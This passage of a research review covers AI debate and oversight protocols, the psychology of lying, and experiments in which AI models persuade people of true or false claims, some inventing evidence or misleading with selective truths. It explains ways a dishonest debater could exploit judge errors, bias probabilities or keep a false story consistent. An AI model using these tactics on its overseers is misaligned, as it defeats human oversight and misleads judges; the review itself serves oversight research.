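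Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that the honest side wins at least 60% of the time in this version, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power, and repeating the debate raises the figure. The honest side needs only slightly more computation than the task itself requires, and the number of human judgments does not grow with the length of the argument. They also formalized the theorem in Lean, so a computer has checked the derivation, but not whether its assumptions fit real debates.

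One assumption is that small changes in people's answers cannot change the result much. If the probability of every answer shifts by at most some amount, the probability of a given final result must shift by less than *K* times that amount, where *K* stays small as the task gets longer. Without this condition, errors too slight to notice could add up over thousands of steps. The number of human answers needed does not grow with the length of the task, but it can still be very large. With *K* = 1, the constants in the protocol require about 20 million human answers to settle one dispute. Constants in such proofs are often far larger than practice would need, so the theorem does not give a realistic estimate of how many answers a debate would take.

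The requirement to write everything out is the more serious limitation. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that the version of an argument a person can judge may be too long for the AI system to produce, even when the version the system uses is short. For a large change to a computer program, the system would have to document how and why every part works. If that were too long to produce, developers would have to return to splitting the argument into large claims and following one branch, which makes obfuscation possible again.

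### Second reply: make the prover find the error

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) still splits claims into subclaims but changes which debater has to find the mistake. One debater, the prover, does the splitting. The other, the estimator, only assigns a probability to each subclaim. The prover picks a subclaim and says whether its probability is too high or too low. The prover then breaks that subclaim down, and the process repeats until a person judges a final small claim. In each round, the prover gains in proportion to the size of the error if it was right about the direction, and loses if it was wrong.

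Suppose, for simplicity, that the prover lays out all 100 steps of the obfuscated argument at once. The estimator says that exactly one step is false and that each step is equally likely to be the false one. It therefore gives every step a 99% chance of being true and the conclusion a 0% chance, and these estimates are consistent with each other. The prover has to show that one of them is wrong. If it bets that some step is more than 99% likely to be true, it gains 0.01 in 99 cases out of 100 and loses 0.99 in the other, so its average gain is zero. Only a prover who knew where the flaw was could do better, by betting that the estimate for that step was too high, but that would reveal the flaw in its own argument.

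Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove two guarantees. First, an honest prover gets a positive average payoff against any estimator if it can answer every subclaim it raises and its argument is stable. Second, for every dishonest prover, even without stability, there is an estimator that keeps the prover's average payoff close to the level its correct answers earn, using computing power not much greater than the prover's. If training brings the prover to its best strategy against an estimator that responds well, and the two conditions on the honest prover almost always hold, the prover answers almost all questions correctly. If its payoff stays below a known threshold, the developers can tell that training has failed.

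Stability means that if each subclaim has at most a small probability of being wrong, the conclusion has at most ρ times that probability of being wrong. If two thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works, a quarter of those studies would have to be wrong to change the majority, so ρ is 4. For the 100-step argument, in which one false step can overturn the conclusion, ρ is 100. The protocol saves a lot of work only when ρ is much smaller than the number of subclaims at each split, so it suits weighing many studies better than checking a long mathematical proof. It rejects unstable arguments even when they are correct, because it cannot distinguish them from obfuscated ones.

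The estimator's extra effort may also be larger in practice than "not too much greater" suggests. With ρ = 4 and a debate of depth 5, the proof guarantees an honest prover a payoff of only 1/4,096, and the estimator must keep dishonest gains well below that. Its computation grows with the inverse square of the dishonest gain allowed, so limiting that gain to a tenth of the honest payoff multiplies the computation by more than a billion. The computation also grows exponentially with the number of subclaims at each split, so each split must have few subclaims.

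### Extensions and weaknesses found in 2026

The July 2026 revision of the prover-estimator paper corrects a mistake in its main theorem. An earlier version defined stability using conditional probabilities, and the proof did not work. Chen, Li and Xun, who are now among the paper's authors, found the error and repaired the theorem by defining stability using the overall probability of each subclaim. Later work studies the corrected condition. For example, *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) links stability to fractional block sensitivity, a measure from the theory of yes-or-no functions.

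Other results make the second debater look less essential. In 2023, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras justified competition by pointing out that the famous theorems about a single prover fail when a task depends on a black-box source of answers, such as human judgment. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) nevertheless describes efficient single-prover protocols for such tasks. According to *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (2026), any debate in which the honest opponent is efficient can be turned into a single-prover protocol with the same guarantees, probably because the judge's side could run an efficient opponent itself. These results do not make lying easier, but they suggest that the guarantees come mainly from checkable arguments and someone willing to search them, and that the searcher need not be a rival trying to win.

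Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, accept the guarantee about the verdict and examine what else the judge learns from the debate. In the 2023 protocol, the judge tolerates small errors in the stated probabilities. With *K* = 1, a probability has to be off by about 1/600 before a challenge succeeds, so a debater can bias every probability slightly and still win. They show that the information this reveals about an unrelated matter can grow in proportion to the number of rounds, even when each round reveals very little. A debater could therefore reach the right verdict and still influence what the judge believes about something else. They propose that the opponent also check for persistent bias across rounds, which leaves less room for this influence but gives the judge more work.

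### What the theorems leave out

All these protocols assume that training finds the strategies in the proofs, that the two debaters don't collude, and that neither can bribe, threaten or otherwise manipulate the judge. They also assume that the debaters can predict human judgment accurately. Even if all these conditions held, the judge could make systematic mistakes.

The 2023 model treats human judgment as an oracle, or source of answers, and defines the truth of a claim as whatever follows from those answers. The oracle can be noisy, so people may disagree about a step as long as the debater correctly states what proportion of them give each answer. But if 90% of people make the same mistake about a step, the honest debater reports 90%, and the protocol rewards it. The theorem therefore guarantees that debate reaches the conclusion people would have reached by examining every step, even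 if they made mistakes along the way.

A dishonest debater could exploit such mistakes in either role. When it writes the argument, it can put its one false step where the judge will wrongly approve it, so its opponent gains nothing by challenging that step. When it is the critic, it can attack a correct step that the judge will wrongly reject. Suppose the judge has a fixed wrong opinion about one step in 1,000. A random check would hit such a step only 0.1% of the time, but an honest argument of 1,000 steps contains at least one about 63% of the time, and a critic who can predict the judge needs only one. The honest debater could try to avoid those steps, but the proofs do not require that an argument without them exists.

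In 2023, Brown-Cohen and colleagues posed the open problem of whether debate could still work if the oracle gave wrong answers to a limited set of questions. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) takes a step toward an answer for a person questioning a single model. Its guarantees depend on limits, in each round, on how often a check passes a false claim and how often the person carries out the check incorrectly. Whoever applies the protocol has to supply both limits. An average error rate from ordinary cases would be too low if the model can predict the person's mistakes.

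## The effort of lying and of keeping a false story consistent

In the formal models, making a false statement takes a debater no more effort than making a true one. Psychologists have found that people usually need more effort to lie than to tell the truth. If the same were true of AI systems, a persuader defending a falsehood would be at a disadvantage even before an opponent replied.

*Lying Takes Time* (Suchotzki, Verschuere and colleagues, 2017) explains why lying should take more effort than telling the truth. An honest speaker only has to recall what happened, while a liar has to make something up, keep the truth in mind to avoid it, and stop it from slipping out. The liar also has to remember the story so far, avoid contradicting anything the listener knows, and watch for signs of suspicion.

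### How the burden grows

The work of keeping a false story consistent grows faster than the story does. Any two statements might contradict each other, and *n* statements form *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, so 10 statements form 45 pairs and 40 form 780. If each pair had an independent 1% chance of containing a contradiction, a story of 10 statements would contain at least one about 36% of the time, and a story of 40 almost always. Three statements can also contradict each other even if any two of them are compatible. For example, a man can't have left work at three, driven two hours to get home and arrived by four, though any two of these could be true. The story also has to match any facts the judge can look up. If there are 20 such facts, checking 40 statements against them takes another 800 comparisons.

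An honest speaker doesn't have to do this work, because true statements never contradict each other.

A clever liar can avoid much of the effort of keeping a false story consistent. True statements can't contradict each other, so the liar only has to check pairs that include a false one. In a story of 40 statements, that means 39 of the 780 pairs if one statement is false, and 345 if ten are. A liar can also make up one complete false scenario and base every answer on it. The answers then agree with each other, and only outside facts can expose them. Some deceivers fake the outside evidence too, as Bernard Madoff did when his firm produced the account statements his clients relied on.

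The judge has the same 780 pairs to compare and does not know which of them include a falsehood, and a contradiction does not hurt the liar's case if nobody notices it.

### Timing people's lies

The clearest evidence that lying takes effort comes from timing people's answers. In one common experiment, participants answer yes-or-no questions on a computer, and the colour of each question signals whether to lie or tell the truth. Each person answers the same questions both ways, so the difference in speed comes from the lying, not the question.

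Suchotzki and colleagues combined 114 studies of this and similar kinds, with 3,307 participants. Among the 90 studies that gave average times, lies took 115 milliseconds longer than truths. After correcting for the tendency of journals to publish large effects, the effect size was 1.05, so the average delay was about as large as the standard deviation of the delay between people. Without the correction, the effect size was 1.26.

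Part of the delay seems to come from inventing the lie. Williams, Bott and colleagues (2013), in *Telling Lies*, had people either name the colour of a square or lie about it. In further experiments, the delay grew when participants had two or three possible lies to choose from instead of one. The delay was smaller when people decided for themselves whether to lie than when the researchers told them to. Since most of these studies use instructed lies, they may overstate how much effort lying takes for a willing liar.

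The evidence on whether practice makes lying easier is mixed. In *When deception becomes easy* (Van Bockstaele, Wilhelm and colleagues, 2015), participants took 1,467 milliseconds to lie and 1,387 to tell the truth, and the gap persisted in a group that lied often. *Reaction Time of Motor Responses in Two-Stimulus Paradigms Involving Deception and Congruity* (Vendemia, Buzan and Simon-Dack, 2005) found the same delay whether or not participants had prepared to deceive. An earlier experiment by Van Bockstaele had suggested that practice does reduce the effort.

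None of these experiments tests the effort of keeping a story consistent, because a participant who denies their own name gives only a single answer. The delay is also hard to find outside the laboratory. Two older meta-analyses of lies in interviews found effects of only 0.13 and 0.02. Suchotzki and colleagues attribute these small effects to crude measurement, since researchers often used stopwatches, timed only a few answers and did not ask people to respond quickly. They may well be right, but a judge in an ordinary conversation works under the same poor conditions.

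Liars can also hide the delay when they answer on a computer. In 17 studies, participants learned how the test worked or how to beat it, for example by slowing down their truthful answers. The effect size fell to 0.13, which is not reliably different from zero. The liars may have worked just as hard, but their response times no longer reliably distinguished lies from truthful answers.

### Making the liar's task harder

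If lying uses up mental capacity, interviewers might expose liars by making the interview more demanding, as the psychologist Aldert Vrij and others proposed in 2006. Suchotzki and colleagues cite studies in which asking for a story in reverse order or asking unexpected questions burdened liars more than honest people and helped observers tell them apart. Vrij, Fisher and Blank combined the evidence for this approach in a 2017 meta-analysis, which Levine, Blair and Carpenter criticised in a 2018 re-examination.

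Honest people may also struggle to do two things at once, and a judge may mistake their difficulty for deceit. Verschuere, Köbis and colleagues (2018), in *Taxing the Brain to Uncover Lying?*, tested this with 21 experiments and 792 participants. People lied and told the truth with and without an added burden, such as memorising letters, lacking sleep or answering questions in a foreign language.

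| Average response time | Truths | Lies | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the burden | 1,019 ms | 1,205 ms | 186 ms |
| With the burden | 1,054 ms | 1,201 ms | 147 ms |

The extra mental load slowed truthful answers but barely affected the speed of lies. It significantly widened the gap in response time between lying and telling the truth in two of the 21 experiments, significantly narrowed it in eight, and had no significant effect in the other 11. Verschuere and colleagues suggest that too much load stops people from retrieving the truth quickly, which removes the speed advantage of telling the truth.

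This is a weak test of Vrij's interviews because the experiments again timed single answers. It still gives debate designers reason to worry that rules straining both sides, such as tight word limits, can hurt the honest debater at least as much as the liar.

### What judges notice

People are poor at noticing lies. Bond and DePaulo (2006), in *Accuracy of deception judgments*, combined results from 206 documents and 24,483 judges with no special training or aids. The judges were right 54% of the time, when guessing would have given 50%. They recognised 61% of truths but only 47% of lies, and believed the other 53% of lies.

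In the odds formula from the counting argument, such a judge's belief multiplies the odds that a statement is true by 61/53, or about 1.15, compared with 95 for the imaginary judge in that example. If half of all statements are true, about 54% of the statements these judges accept will be true.

So lying can take effort without the judge noticing any difference. Measurements can sometimes detect what people miss. *Memory‐Based Deception Detection* describes an experiment in which participants committed a mock crime, then pressed keys to show whether they recognised certain details. Researchers correctly classified 89% of the guilty participants from their response times. A judge reading an essay has no response times to examine, and the test depends on the liar not knowing how to beat it.

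The number of details in a story is the best of the commonly studied verbal cues to lying, according to Vrij, Palena and colleagues (2021) in *The relationship between complications, common knowledge details and self-handicapping strategies and veracity*. Truth-tellers typically give more details, with an effect size of 0.55. If the number of details follows a bell curve in both groups, a random truth-teller gives more than a random liar about 65% of the time.

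The effort of lying protects a judge if it makes the lie visibly worse or discourages the speaker from lying. It does little to discourage a generator trained on a judge's verdicts, because a convincing falsehood that took twice as much work would usually get the same reward as a truth that was easy to find. Effort would discourage lying only if developers penalized it or the generator reached a limit on how much work it could do.

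### Which costs would an AI model pay?

Some of the costs of lying come from human limits that AI models don't share. The comparison below is reasoning and not measurement.

| Part of the cost | How it might change for a language model |
|---|---|
| Holding back the truth | Unclear. Training for honesty may make a model worse at arguing for what it would normally deny, but further training could remove the handicap. |
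| Inventing a story | Still takes computation, though a model can write many versions and keep the best. |
| Remembering the story | Nearly disappears while the whole exchange fits in the text that the model can read at once. |
| Avoiding contradictions | Remains, but a model can check a draft before submitting it and does not tire. |
| Rehearsing | Becomes much cheaper, because training can include a very large number of attempts at fooling the same judge. |

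A computer can easily check 780 pairs. Working out whether many statements can all be true together is much harder, since a contradiction may appear only after a long chain of inference. A liar of any ability would face this difficulty, but the liar only needs to avoid contradictions that the judge or an opponent could find, and there may be very few of these if the judge is weak and there is no opponent.

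The human experiments also don't measure the effort of finding the truth. Participants know their own names and what colour they see, so the truthful answer comes to mind at once, and the extra 115 milliseconds is the time they take to give a different one. A generator that cannot solve a problem has no true answer to suppress, so the psychological evidence is most relevant to a model that has found the right answer but argues for a wrong one.

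### Models arguing against their own answers

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) point out in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* that a debater defending a wrong answer it believes is right is not lying, and that earlier experiments had not checked what the debaters believed. They define a model's belief as the answer it gives consistently. They asked four models 300 subjective questions, such as whether a personal trainer should claim more certifications than they have. Each model answered every question five times, then answered reworded versions. They dropped every question on which any model was inconsistent, which left 145.

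The four models were o3 and GPT-4o from OpenAI, Claude Sonnet 4 from Anthropic and Gemini 2.0 Flash from Google. Every pair of models debated, and each debater had three turns of about 200 words. Claude 3.5 Haiku, a weaker model, judged the debates. The models also took part in consultancy, where one model argued its case and the judge asked questions.

All four models won more often when they argued for their own beliefs, in both debate and consultancy. In debates where the two sides took turns, the advantage was relatively small for o3, the strongest debater, and for Gemini 2.0 Flash, one of the two weakest. Four models are too few to show whether the advantage shrinks as debaters become more capable.

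Carro and colleagues also had GPT-5-chat, another OpenAI model, compare arguments that a single model had written for and against its own belief, without telling GPT-5-chat which was which. GPT-5-chat tended to rate the arguments *against* the belief as clearer, more relevant and better supported by evidence. Those arguments also contained more attacks on the opponent.

Carro and colleagues conclude that the results support the claim that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie. They explain the higher ratings by analogy with people, for whom lying takes effort and often produces longer and more elaborate stories. The analogy is doubtful, since the evidence on details suggests that honest people say more, and the 200-word limit left little room for longer arguments. They acknowledge that it is unclear how far human patterns carry over to AI systems.

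The judge's prior opinions could also help explain the win rates. The judge tended to choose the same answer to a question no matter who argued for it, in about 85% of judgments in the debates and 78% in consultancy. Carro and colleagues take this as a sign that the judge's prior opinions mattered a great deal. If the debaters and the judge mostly shared opinions, as seems likely for questions like the one about the trainer, a model arguing for its own belief was usually also arguing for the judge's.

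The instructions may also have contributed. They described the judge to the debaters as someone whose opinions conflicted with the model's belief, such as a vindictive person inclined towards vigilante justice, but the actual judge was told to be objective. When the models could choose a side, they often switched to the one the described judge would prefer, which they rarely did without the description. A model that argued against its belief may therefore have written for a sympathetic judge rather than the objective one.

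Another explanation, as Carro and colleagues note, is that developers had trained these models to be honest. If so, part of the handicap would come from that training, and a developer might remove that part by rewarding a model for winning debates.

The study measured verdicts and ratings, so it cannot show whether arguing for a falsehood took more computation. A more direct test would give a model the same amount of reasoning for both sides of questions with known answers, then reduce that amount step by step. If arguing for the false side takes more computation, its win rate should fall sooner.

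### Questioning a copy of the debater

A good memory helps an AI debater that lies and adapts its story as the debate goes on. Cross-examination removes this advantage by letting a debater question a copy of its opponent. Barnes, Christiano and colleagues explain in *Writeup* how their team at OpenAI developed this rule in 2019 using debates about physics puzzles, in which one debater honestly defended the right answer and the other defended a wrong one. The goal was for judges who found the puzzles confusing to choose correctly more than 90% of the time, within ten minutes.

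Free-form debates did not work reliably, even with clever, motivated judges who spent about an hour on them. The dishonest debater often avoided making precise claims. In one debate about floating ice, the honest debater asked whether the water level would stay the same if the ice varied in density. The opponent asked what varying density meant and raised a new question, which gained time and changed the subject.

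When the team made debaters focus on one claim at a time, the dishonest side exploited ambiguity. In a puzzle about an iceberg with a large air bubble, a debater argued that when the air escapes, the iceberg sinks lower and displaces more water, so the water spills over. "The iceberg" can mean the ice together with the air, or the ice alone. The ice alone does displace more water, but the water spills over only if the total displacement increases, and it does not. The debater could defend each claim with whichever meaning suited it.

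Cross-examination prevents the switch because the copy of the opponent dates from just after the statement was made, so it cannot fit its answer to the current dispute. In the iceberg debate, the honest side asks whether "the iceberg's displacement" includes the air.

- If the copy answers that it means only the ice, the honest debater attacks the conclusion, because more displacement by the ice does not mean more in total.
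- If it answers that it means both, the honest debater attacks the claim that the iceberg sinks lower, because the air does not sink but escapes.
- If it refuses to choose, the honest debater shows the judge the evasive reply.

A debater can ask its opponent the same question about ten times and pick which answer to show the judge. A liar whose answers vary risks exposing a contradiction, so it does best to fix every detail of its argument at the start and keep the whole story consistent, including parts the debate may never reach. Most of the questioning happens out of the judge's sight, so the judge does not have to compare every pair of answers.

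Nobody can copy a human debater, so the team proposed substitutes. For example, if an answer surprises the questioner, the debate goes back to the earlier round, the opponent commits to an answer, and both sides continue from there. With an AI debater, developers can run the same model on the transcript up to that point.

In the idealised mathematical model, cross-examination extends what debate can settle from PSPACE to NEXP, a class that includes questions whose answers require exponentially long proofs. There is much less practical evidence. Barnes and colleagues give worked examples and write that the cross-examination rule seems to help, but they don't report how often judges chose correctly. They also suspect that some mixture of evasion and inconsistency might still defeat it.

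Barnes and colleagues also expect trouble in training. The rule rewards a debater for being unpredictable to its opponent while giving the same answers as its other copies, but the opponent may be a copy of the same model. They think this game may have no stable solution.

Unlike two human accomplices, copies of an AI model also have identical internal parameters. If training has given the model a settled false story, every copy can tell it without communicating. Cross-examination then keeps the liar from changing the story, but the judge still has to recognise the false part once the honest debater points to it. Cross-examination helps even less against an obfuscated argument, because a liar who does not know which step is false can answer every question about the steps consistently.

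## Experiments that compare persuading people of true and of false claims

To measure the truth advantage, researchers randomly assign the same AI model to argue the true or the false side of each question, then count how often people end up agreeing with it. These experiments are consultancies with a human judge.

Early results conflicted. Google reported in *Gemma 2* (2024) that, in a test on 100 people, its model was more persuasive when it told the truth than when it lied. *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (2024) reported that, among 1,192 participants, explanations justifying misinformation were more persuasive than honest explanations. Three later sets of experiments help explain the disagreement.

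### Judges who are unsure

Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, analysed data from 3,996 American adults in four studies. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated their belief in it from 0 to 100. The researchers kept only people whose rating was between 25 and 75, then randomly assigned them to chat with an AI model that argued either for or against the theory. In three of the four studies, the model was allowed to invent evidence. Participants could send up to ten messages, and a typical chat in the first three studies lasted five to six minutes. An automated fact-check rated 91% of the theories false and 2% true, so the models that argued for a theory were nearly always arguing for a false claim.

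Study 1 used a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o with almost all its safeguards removed. Average belief started at 55. It rose by 13.6 points when the model argued for the theory and fell by 12.1 when the model argued against it, a difference that could easily be chance. With ordinary GPT-4o in Study 2, belief rose by 11.9 points and fell by 12.9. The ordinary model tried to promote the theory in 97% of chats, so its safeguards made almost no difference.

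The truth had one advantage that the averages don't show. In Study 1, 16% of people moved at least 40 points when the model argued against the theory, compared with 7% when it argued for it. Promoting a theory convinced many people that it might have some merit, while debunking led a smaller number to abandon it. How much this helps a judge depends on the judge's standard for accepting a claim. If the judge accepts whatever seems more likely than not, a 13-point shift can be enough to change the verdict. A judge who accepts only near-certain claims is harder to win over with small shifts.

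In Study 1, participants rated the arguments for the theory as stronger than those against it (4.11 versus 3.84 out of 5), and their trust in AI rose more after hearing them. Their ratings therefore gave no sign that the arguments were misleading. Costello and colleagues suggest that the model arguing for the theory may have seemed more agreeable because it affirmed something people already half believed.

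### Measuring against what the judge already knew

Quiz questions have clearer right and wrong answers. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) gave 888 people ten two-choice questions on trivia, illusions and forecasts. During the quiz, 354 people chatted with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 354 with a human persuader, and 180 worked alone. Quiz takers earned money for right answers, and human persuaders earned money when the quiz taker chose the answer they were arguing for. For each question, a random draw decided whether the persuader argued for the right or the wrong answer. Claude's instructions allowed it to lie.

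| Persuader | Quiz takers agreed when it argued for the right answer | Quiz takers agreed when it argued for the wrong answer | Change in accuracy compared with working alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 88.6% | 45.7% | +12.2 points when truthful, −15.1 when deceptive |
| Paid people | 85.1% | 35.4% | +7.8 points when truthful, −7.8 when deceptive |

Most of the 43-point gap between Claude's agreement rates for true and false answers comes from what the quiz takers already knew, rather than from truth being easier to argue for. People working alone got 70.2% right, so a persuader with no influence would have appeared to succeed on about 70% of true answers and 30% of false ones. Claude lowered accuracy slightly more when it argued for false answers than it raised accuracy when it argued for true ones.

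That comparison is also biased, because people who already answer 70% of questions correctly have less room to improve than to get worse. The truthful Claude removed about 41% of the errors people would have made alone (12.2 of 29.8 points). The deceptive Claude turned about 22% of their right answers into wrong ones (15.1 of 70.2). By this measure, the truthful Claude was almost twice as persuasive as the deceptive one.

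Someone who relies on the judge's verdict needs to know how much it raises the odds that an answer is right. In the odds formula from the counting argument, the choice of a person working alone multiplies those odds by about 2.4 (70.2/29.8). The factor is still about 2.4 with a paid human persuader, but it drops to 1.9 with Claude. So Claude's persuasion made people's verdicts less informative, even though they agreed with it far more often when it was right.

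Claude's lead over the paid persuaders was also larger for wrong answers (10.3 points) than for right ones (3.5 points). In a follow-up, DeepSeek v3 beat human persuaders only when it argued for wrong answers. Human persuaders already won agreement on 85% of the right answers in the main experiment, which left the models little room to do better.

### Judges who are already confident

Prior knowledge explains part of the disagreement between studies. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, ran four experiments with 30 two-choice questions, mostly about physics, probability and logic. Participants answered all of them and rated their confidence. They then discussed five with an adviser, for up to five minutes each, and answered those again. The adviser, usually an AI model (GPT-4.5 in the first three experiments and GPT-5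 in the fourth), argued for whichever answer the researchers assigned.

In Experiments 1 and 2, the final conversation was about a question participants were unsure about, and the adviser always disagreed with them. In Experiment 1, the adviser changed their minds 82% of the time when it argued for a false answer and 76% of the time when it argued for a true one, a difference that could be due to chance.

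The AI had a truth advantage, meaning it overturned wrong answers more often than right ones, only when people were already very confident in their answers. Jones and colleagues pooled 677 conversations in which the AI disagreed with the participant and its record gave no clue to whether it was right this time. The estimated advantage was about 1 percentage point for participants who were 50% confident and about 17 points for those who were 90% confident. In the 90% group, the AI overturned an estimated 77% of wrong answers but only 60% of right ones. Almost all of the advantage arose because participants who were right were much harder to mislead when they were confident.

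This finding fits the conspiracy studies, which excluded everyone with a firm opinion. It also makes a truth advantage less reassuring. Participants were at least 90% confident in only 21% of their initial answers, and 45% of those answers were wrong. People also tend to ask AI systems about things they are unsure of, and a judge supervising a more capable system will often be unsure too.

### Falsehoods that are hard to defend

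Confidence helped only when the adviser had to argue its case. In Experiment 3, some participants saw a one-line hint that named an answer but gave no reasons. Without feedback, hints that contradicted participants' answers changed their minds 25% of the time when the hint was true and 32% when it was false. In conversation, the figures were 81% and 48%. Each adviser in this comparison was either always right or always wrong, so its record could account for some of the difference.

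Some false answers are hard to defend once a participant examines them. One question was when a sourdough starter that doubles in size every day for ten days reaches half its final size. The answer is day 9, since one more doubling completes the growth. When GPT-4.5 had to argue for day 5, it gave up that position in 54% of conversations. Across the experiments, AI advisers abandoned a false position in 8.0% of conversations and a true one in only 1 of 1,467.

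This protection varies with the question and the model. Persuaders never conceded on 11 of the 30 questions. GPT-5 never conceded in its 702 conversations, although by then the researchers had dropped the questions that had led to the most concessions.

Human persuaders had more trouble with falsehoods. In Experiment 4, where participants were again confident, people succeeded 65% of the time when arguing for the truth and 33% when arguing for a falsehood. GPT-5 succeeded 78% and 63% of the time, respectively. Its gap narrowly missed statistical significance, and the experiment was too small to establish that the truth advantage differed between people and the model. People did worst, with 26% success, when defending a false answer after choosing the true one themselves, which fits the psychological evidence that lying takes effort.

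For the AI advisers, Jones and colleagues could not separate the effect of truth from the effect of the model's own opinion, because the true answer was also the one the model would have given if asked neutrally. The advantage might therefore come from the model arguing for its own view, as in Carro and colleagues' debates. If so, it would disappear on questions the model gets wrong.

### Taking away permission to fabricate

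In all three sets of experiments, the AI persuaders could say false things. In Study 3, however, Costello and colleagues gave ordinary GPT-4o the same task as in Study 2 but told it always to use accurate and truthful arguments. Belief rose by 4.6 points when the model argued for the theory, compared with 11.9 in Study 2, and still fell by 11.0 when it argued against. An automated check rated 5.9% of the model's claims for the theory false, down from 22.8%.

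The rule worked in two ways. In about 15% of the chats where GPT-4o was supposed to promote the theory, it did not really try and often argued against the theory while presenting the facts, and belief fell by 14.4 points. When the model did try, it had about 64% of its earlier effect. Much of the persuasion in such chats comes from evidence. In *Just the Facts* (2026), an AI system that had to argue without evidence or reasoned counterargument was about 7 points less effective at reducing conspiracy beliefs.

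The remaining effect came largely from true statements used to mislead, which Costello and colleagues call paltering. The model picked suggestive facts, left out context or placed true claims side by side to imply a false conclusion. Even in Studies 1 and 2, the quarter of promoting chats whose claims were most accurate raised belief by 10.7 and 11.5 points. A judge who checks each claim separately will therefore miss some convincing falsehoods, as in Kovařík and Carey's formal model.

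Study 4 tested four newer models with their usual safeguards and permission to invent evidence. Three of them promoted the theories effectively.

| Model | Change in belief when arguing for the theory | Change in belief when arguing against it | Share of its claims for the theory rated false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 | 40.7% |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 | 82.1% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 | 88.6% |

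Claude made far fewer false claims than the other two and raised belief the most, though three models are too few to establish a pattern. The fourth model, GPT-5.2, mostly ignored the instruction and argued against the theory, so belief fell by 14.0 points. Only 3.6% of its claims were false.

A developer can give the truth an advantage by making the persuader honest, but the advantage then comes from the persuader's behaviour, not from the judge's ability to tell truth from falsehood. Relying on this advantage would be unwise when the generator is trained on a judge's verdicts, because that training could reward it for being dishonest.

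### Feedback and correction

People might still learn from experience which advisers to trust. Jones and colleagues tested this by making the adviser either right in all of the first four conversations or wrong in all of them. In Experiment 3, the adviser always argued for the wrong answer in the fifth conversation, which was about the question that the participant had answered correctly with the most confidence (95% on average).

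| The adviser's record in the first four conversations | Changed the participant's mind, without feedback | Changed the participant's mind, with feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Always right | 38% | 67% |
| Always wrong | 48% | 21% |

Without feedback, an adviser that had always been wrong did no worse than one that had always been right. The 10-point difference in its favour could be chance. Participants had resisted many of its false claims, but this didn't make them trust it less later. Jones and colleagues suggest that participants were confident enough to keep their own answers but not confident enough to conclude that the adviser was unreliable.

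When participants learned the right answer after each conversation, they became much warier of the adviser that was always wrong. But the same feedback helped an adviser with a perfect record talk two thirds of people out of a correct answer they had been almost sure of. A generator that is honest whenever the judge can check the answer could build trust this way, then use it to mislead the judge on a question the judge cannot check.

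The quiz takers learned a little from their own judgment. Agreement with Claude's wrong answers fell by about 1.6 points per question, while agreement with its right answers did not change reliably. When a quiz taker stayed at least 80% confident in the right answer even though Claude had argued against it, later agreement with Claude fell from 72.6% to 60.5%. These analyses were exploratory, and people who resist one falsehood may be harder to persuade in general.

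A direct correction worked better. After the promoting chats in Study 1, Costello and colleagues told participants that the AI might have used false information. A fresh copy of GPT-4o then rebutted its false claims one by one. Belief fell by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below its level before the chats. The conditions were unusually favourable because the correction came immediately and the correcting model had both the full conversation and the persuader's instructions. An opponent in a debate would normally have to work out which claims were false, and its rival could reply.

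### What lay participants cannot show about experts

The judges in these experiments were online volunteers and psychology students. In Jones and colleagues' first experiment, conversations lasted 1.2 minutes on average, and nobody paid the participants for being right. Those participants and the quiz takers had to answer without looking anything up. Experts judging an AI system's work may have days to do it, as well as reference books, colleagues and software that tests the result. They also know more, and the effect of confidence suggests that confident, correct experts would be harder to mislead.

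The available evidence on whether expertise protects people from persuasion is weak. Participants who rated themselves as more expert in a subject answered more questions correctly before the conversation, but they were no better at resisting persuasion. Only 3% of the ratings were "advanced", so the result may not hold for professionals. Willingness to think hard predicted resistance better than expertise did.

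Professionals can also follow bad advice. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. The suggestions contained no arguments, so the experiment measured trust in a machine's answer more than susceptibility to persuasion.

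Experts also sign their verdicts, which may make them more careful. In Study 4, participants wrote a mock social media post about their theory before and after the chat and rated how likely they would be to share it. Arguments against the theory reduced the proportion of people willing to post in its favour by 23.9 percentage points. Arguments for it raised that proportion by less than 9 points with every model, even though both kinds of argument changed private beliefs by about the same amount. Costello and colleagues think people are more cautious about sharing something that might be false. An expert who signs a report might be similarly cautious, but nobody in these studies had a professional reputation at stake.

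## What makes AI persuaders effective, and what happens to accuracy

The persuaders in those experiments were mostly ordinary models that researchers had told which side to argue. A developer can also make a model more persuasive by changing its instructions, training it, or sending only its most effective replies. Optimizing for persuasion would make the model more accurate if true claims persuaded people better than false ones, but its accuracy could fall if people found both equally persuasive.

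*The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments on what makes AI persuasive, with 76,977 adults in the UK. Participants rated their agreement with a political stance from 0 to 100, chatted with one of 19 models that argued for it, and rated it again. The chats covered 707 stances and lasted nine minutes on average. The researchers measured persuasion by comparing final opinions with those of a control group that had no persuasive chat. They randomly assigned each model one of eight strategies, such as storytelling, appealing to the person's moral values, or presenting facts and evidence.

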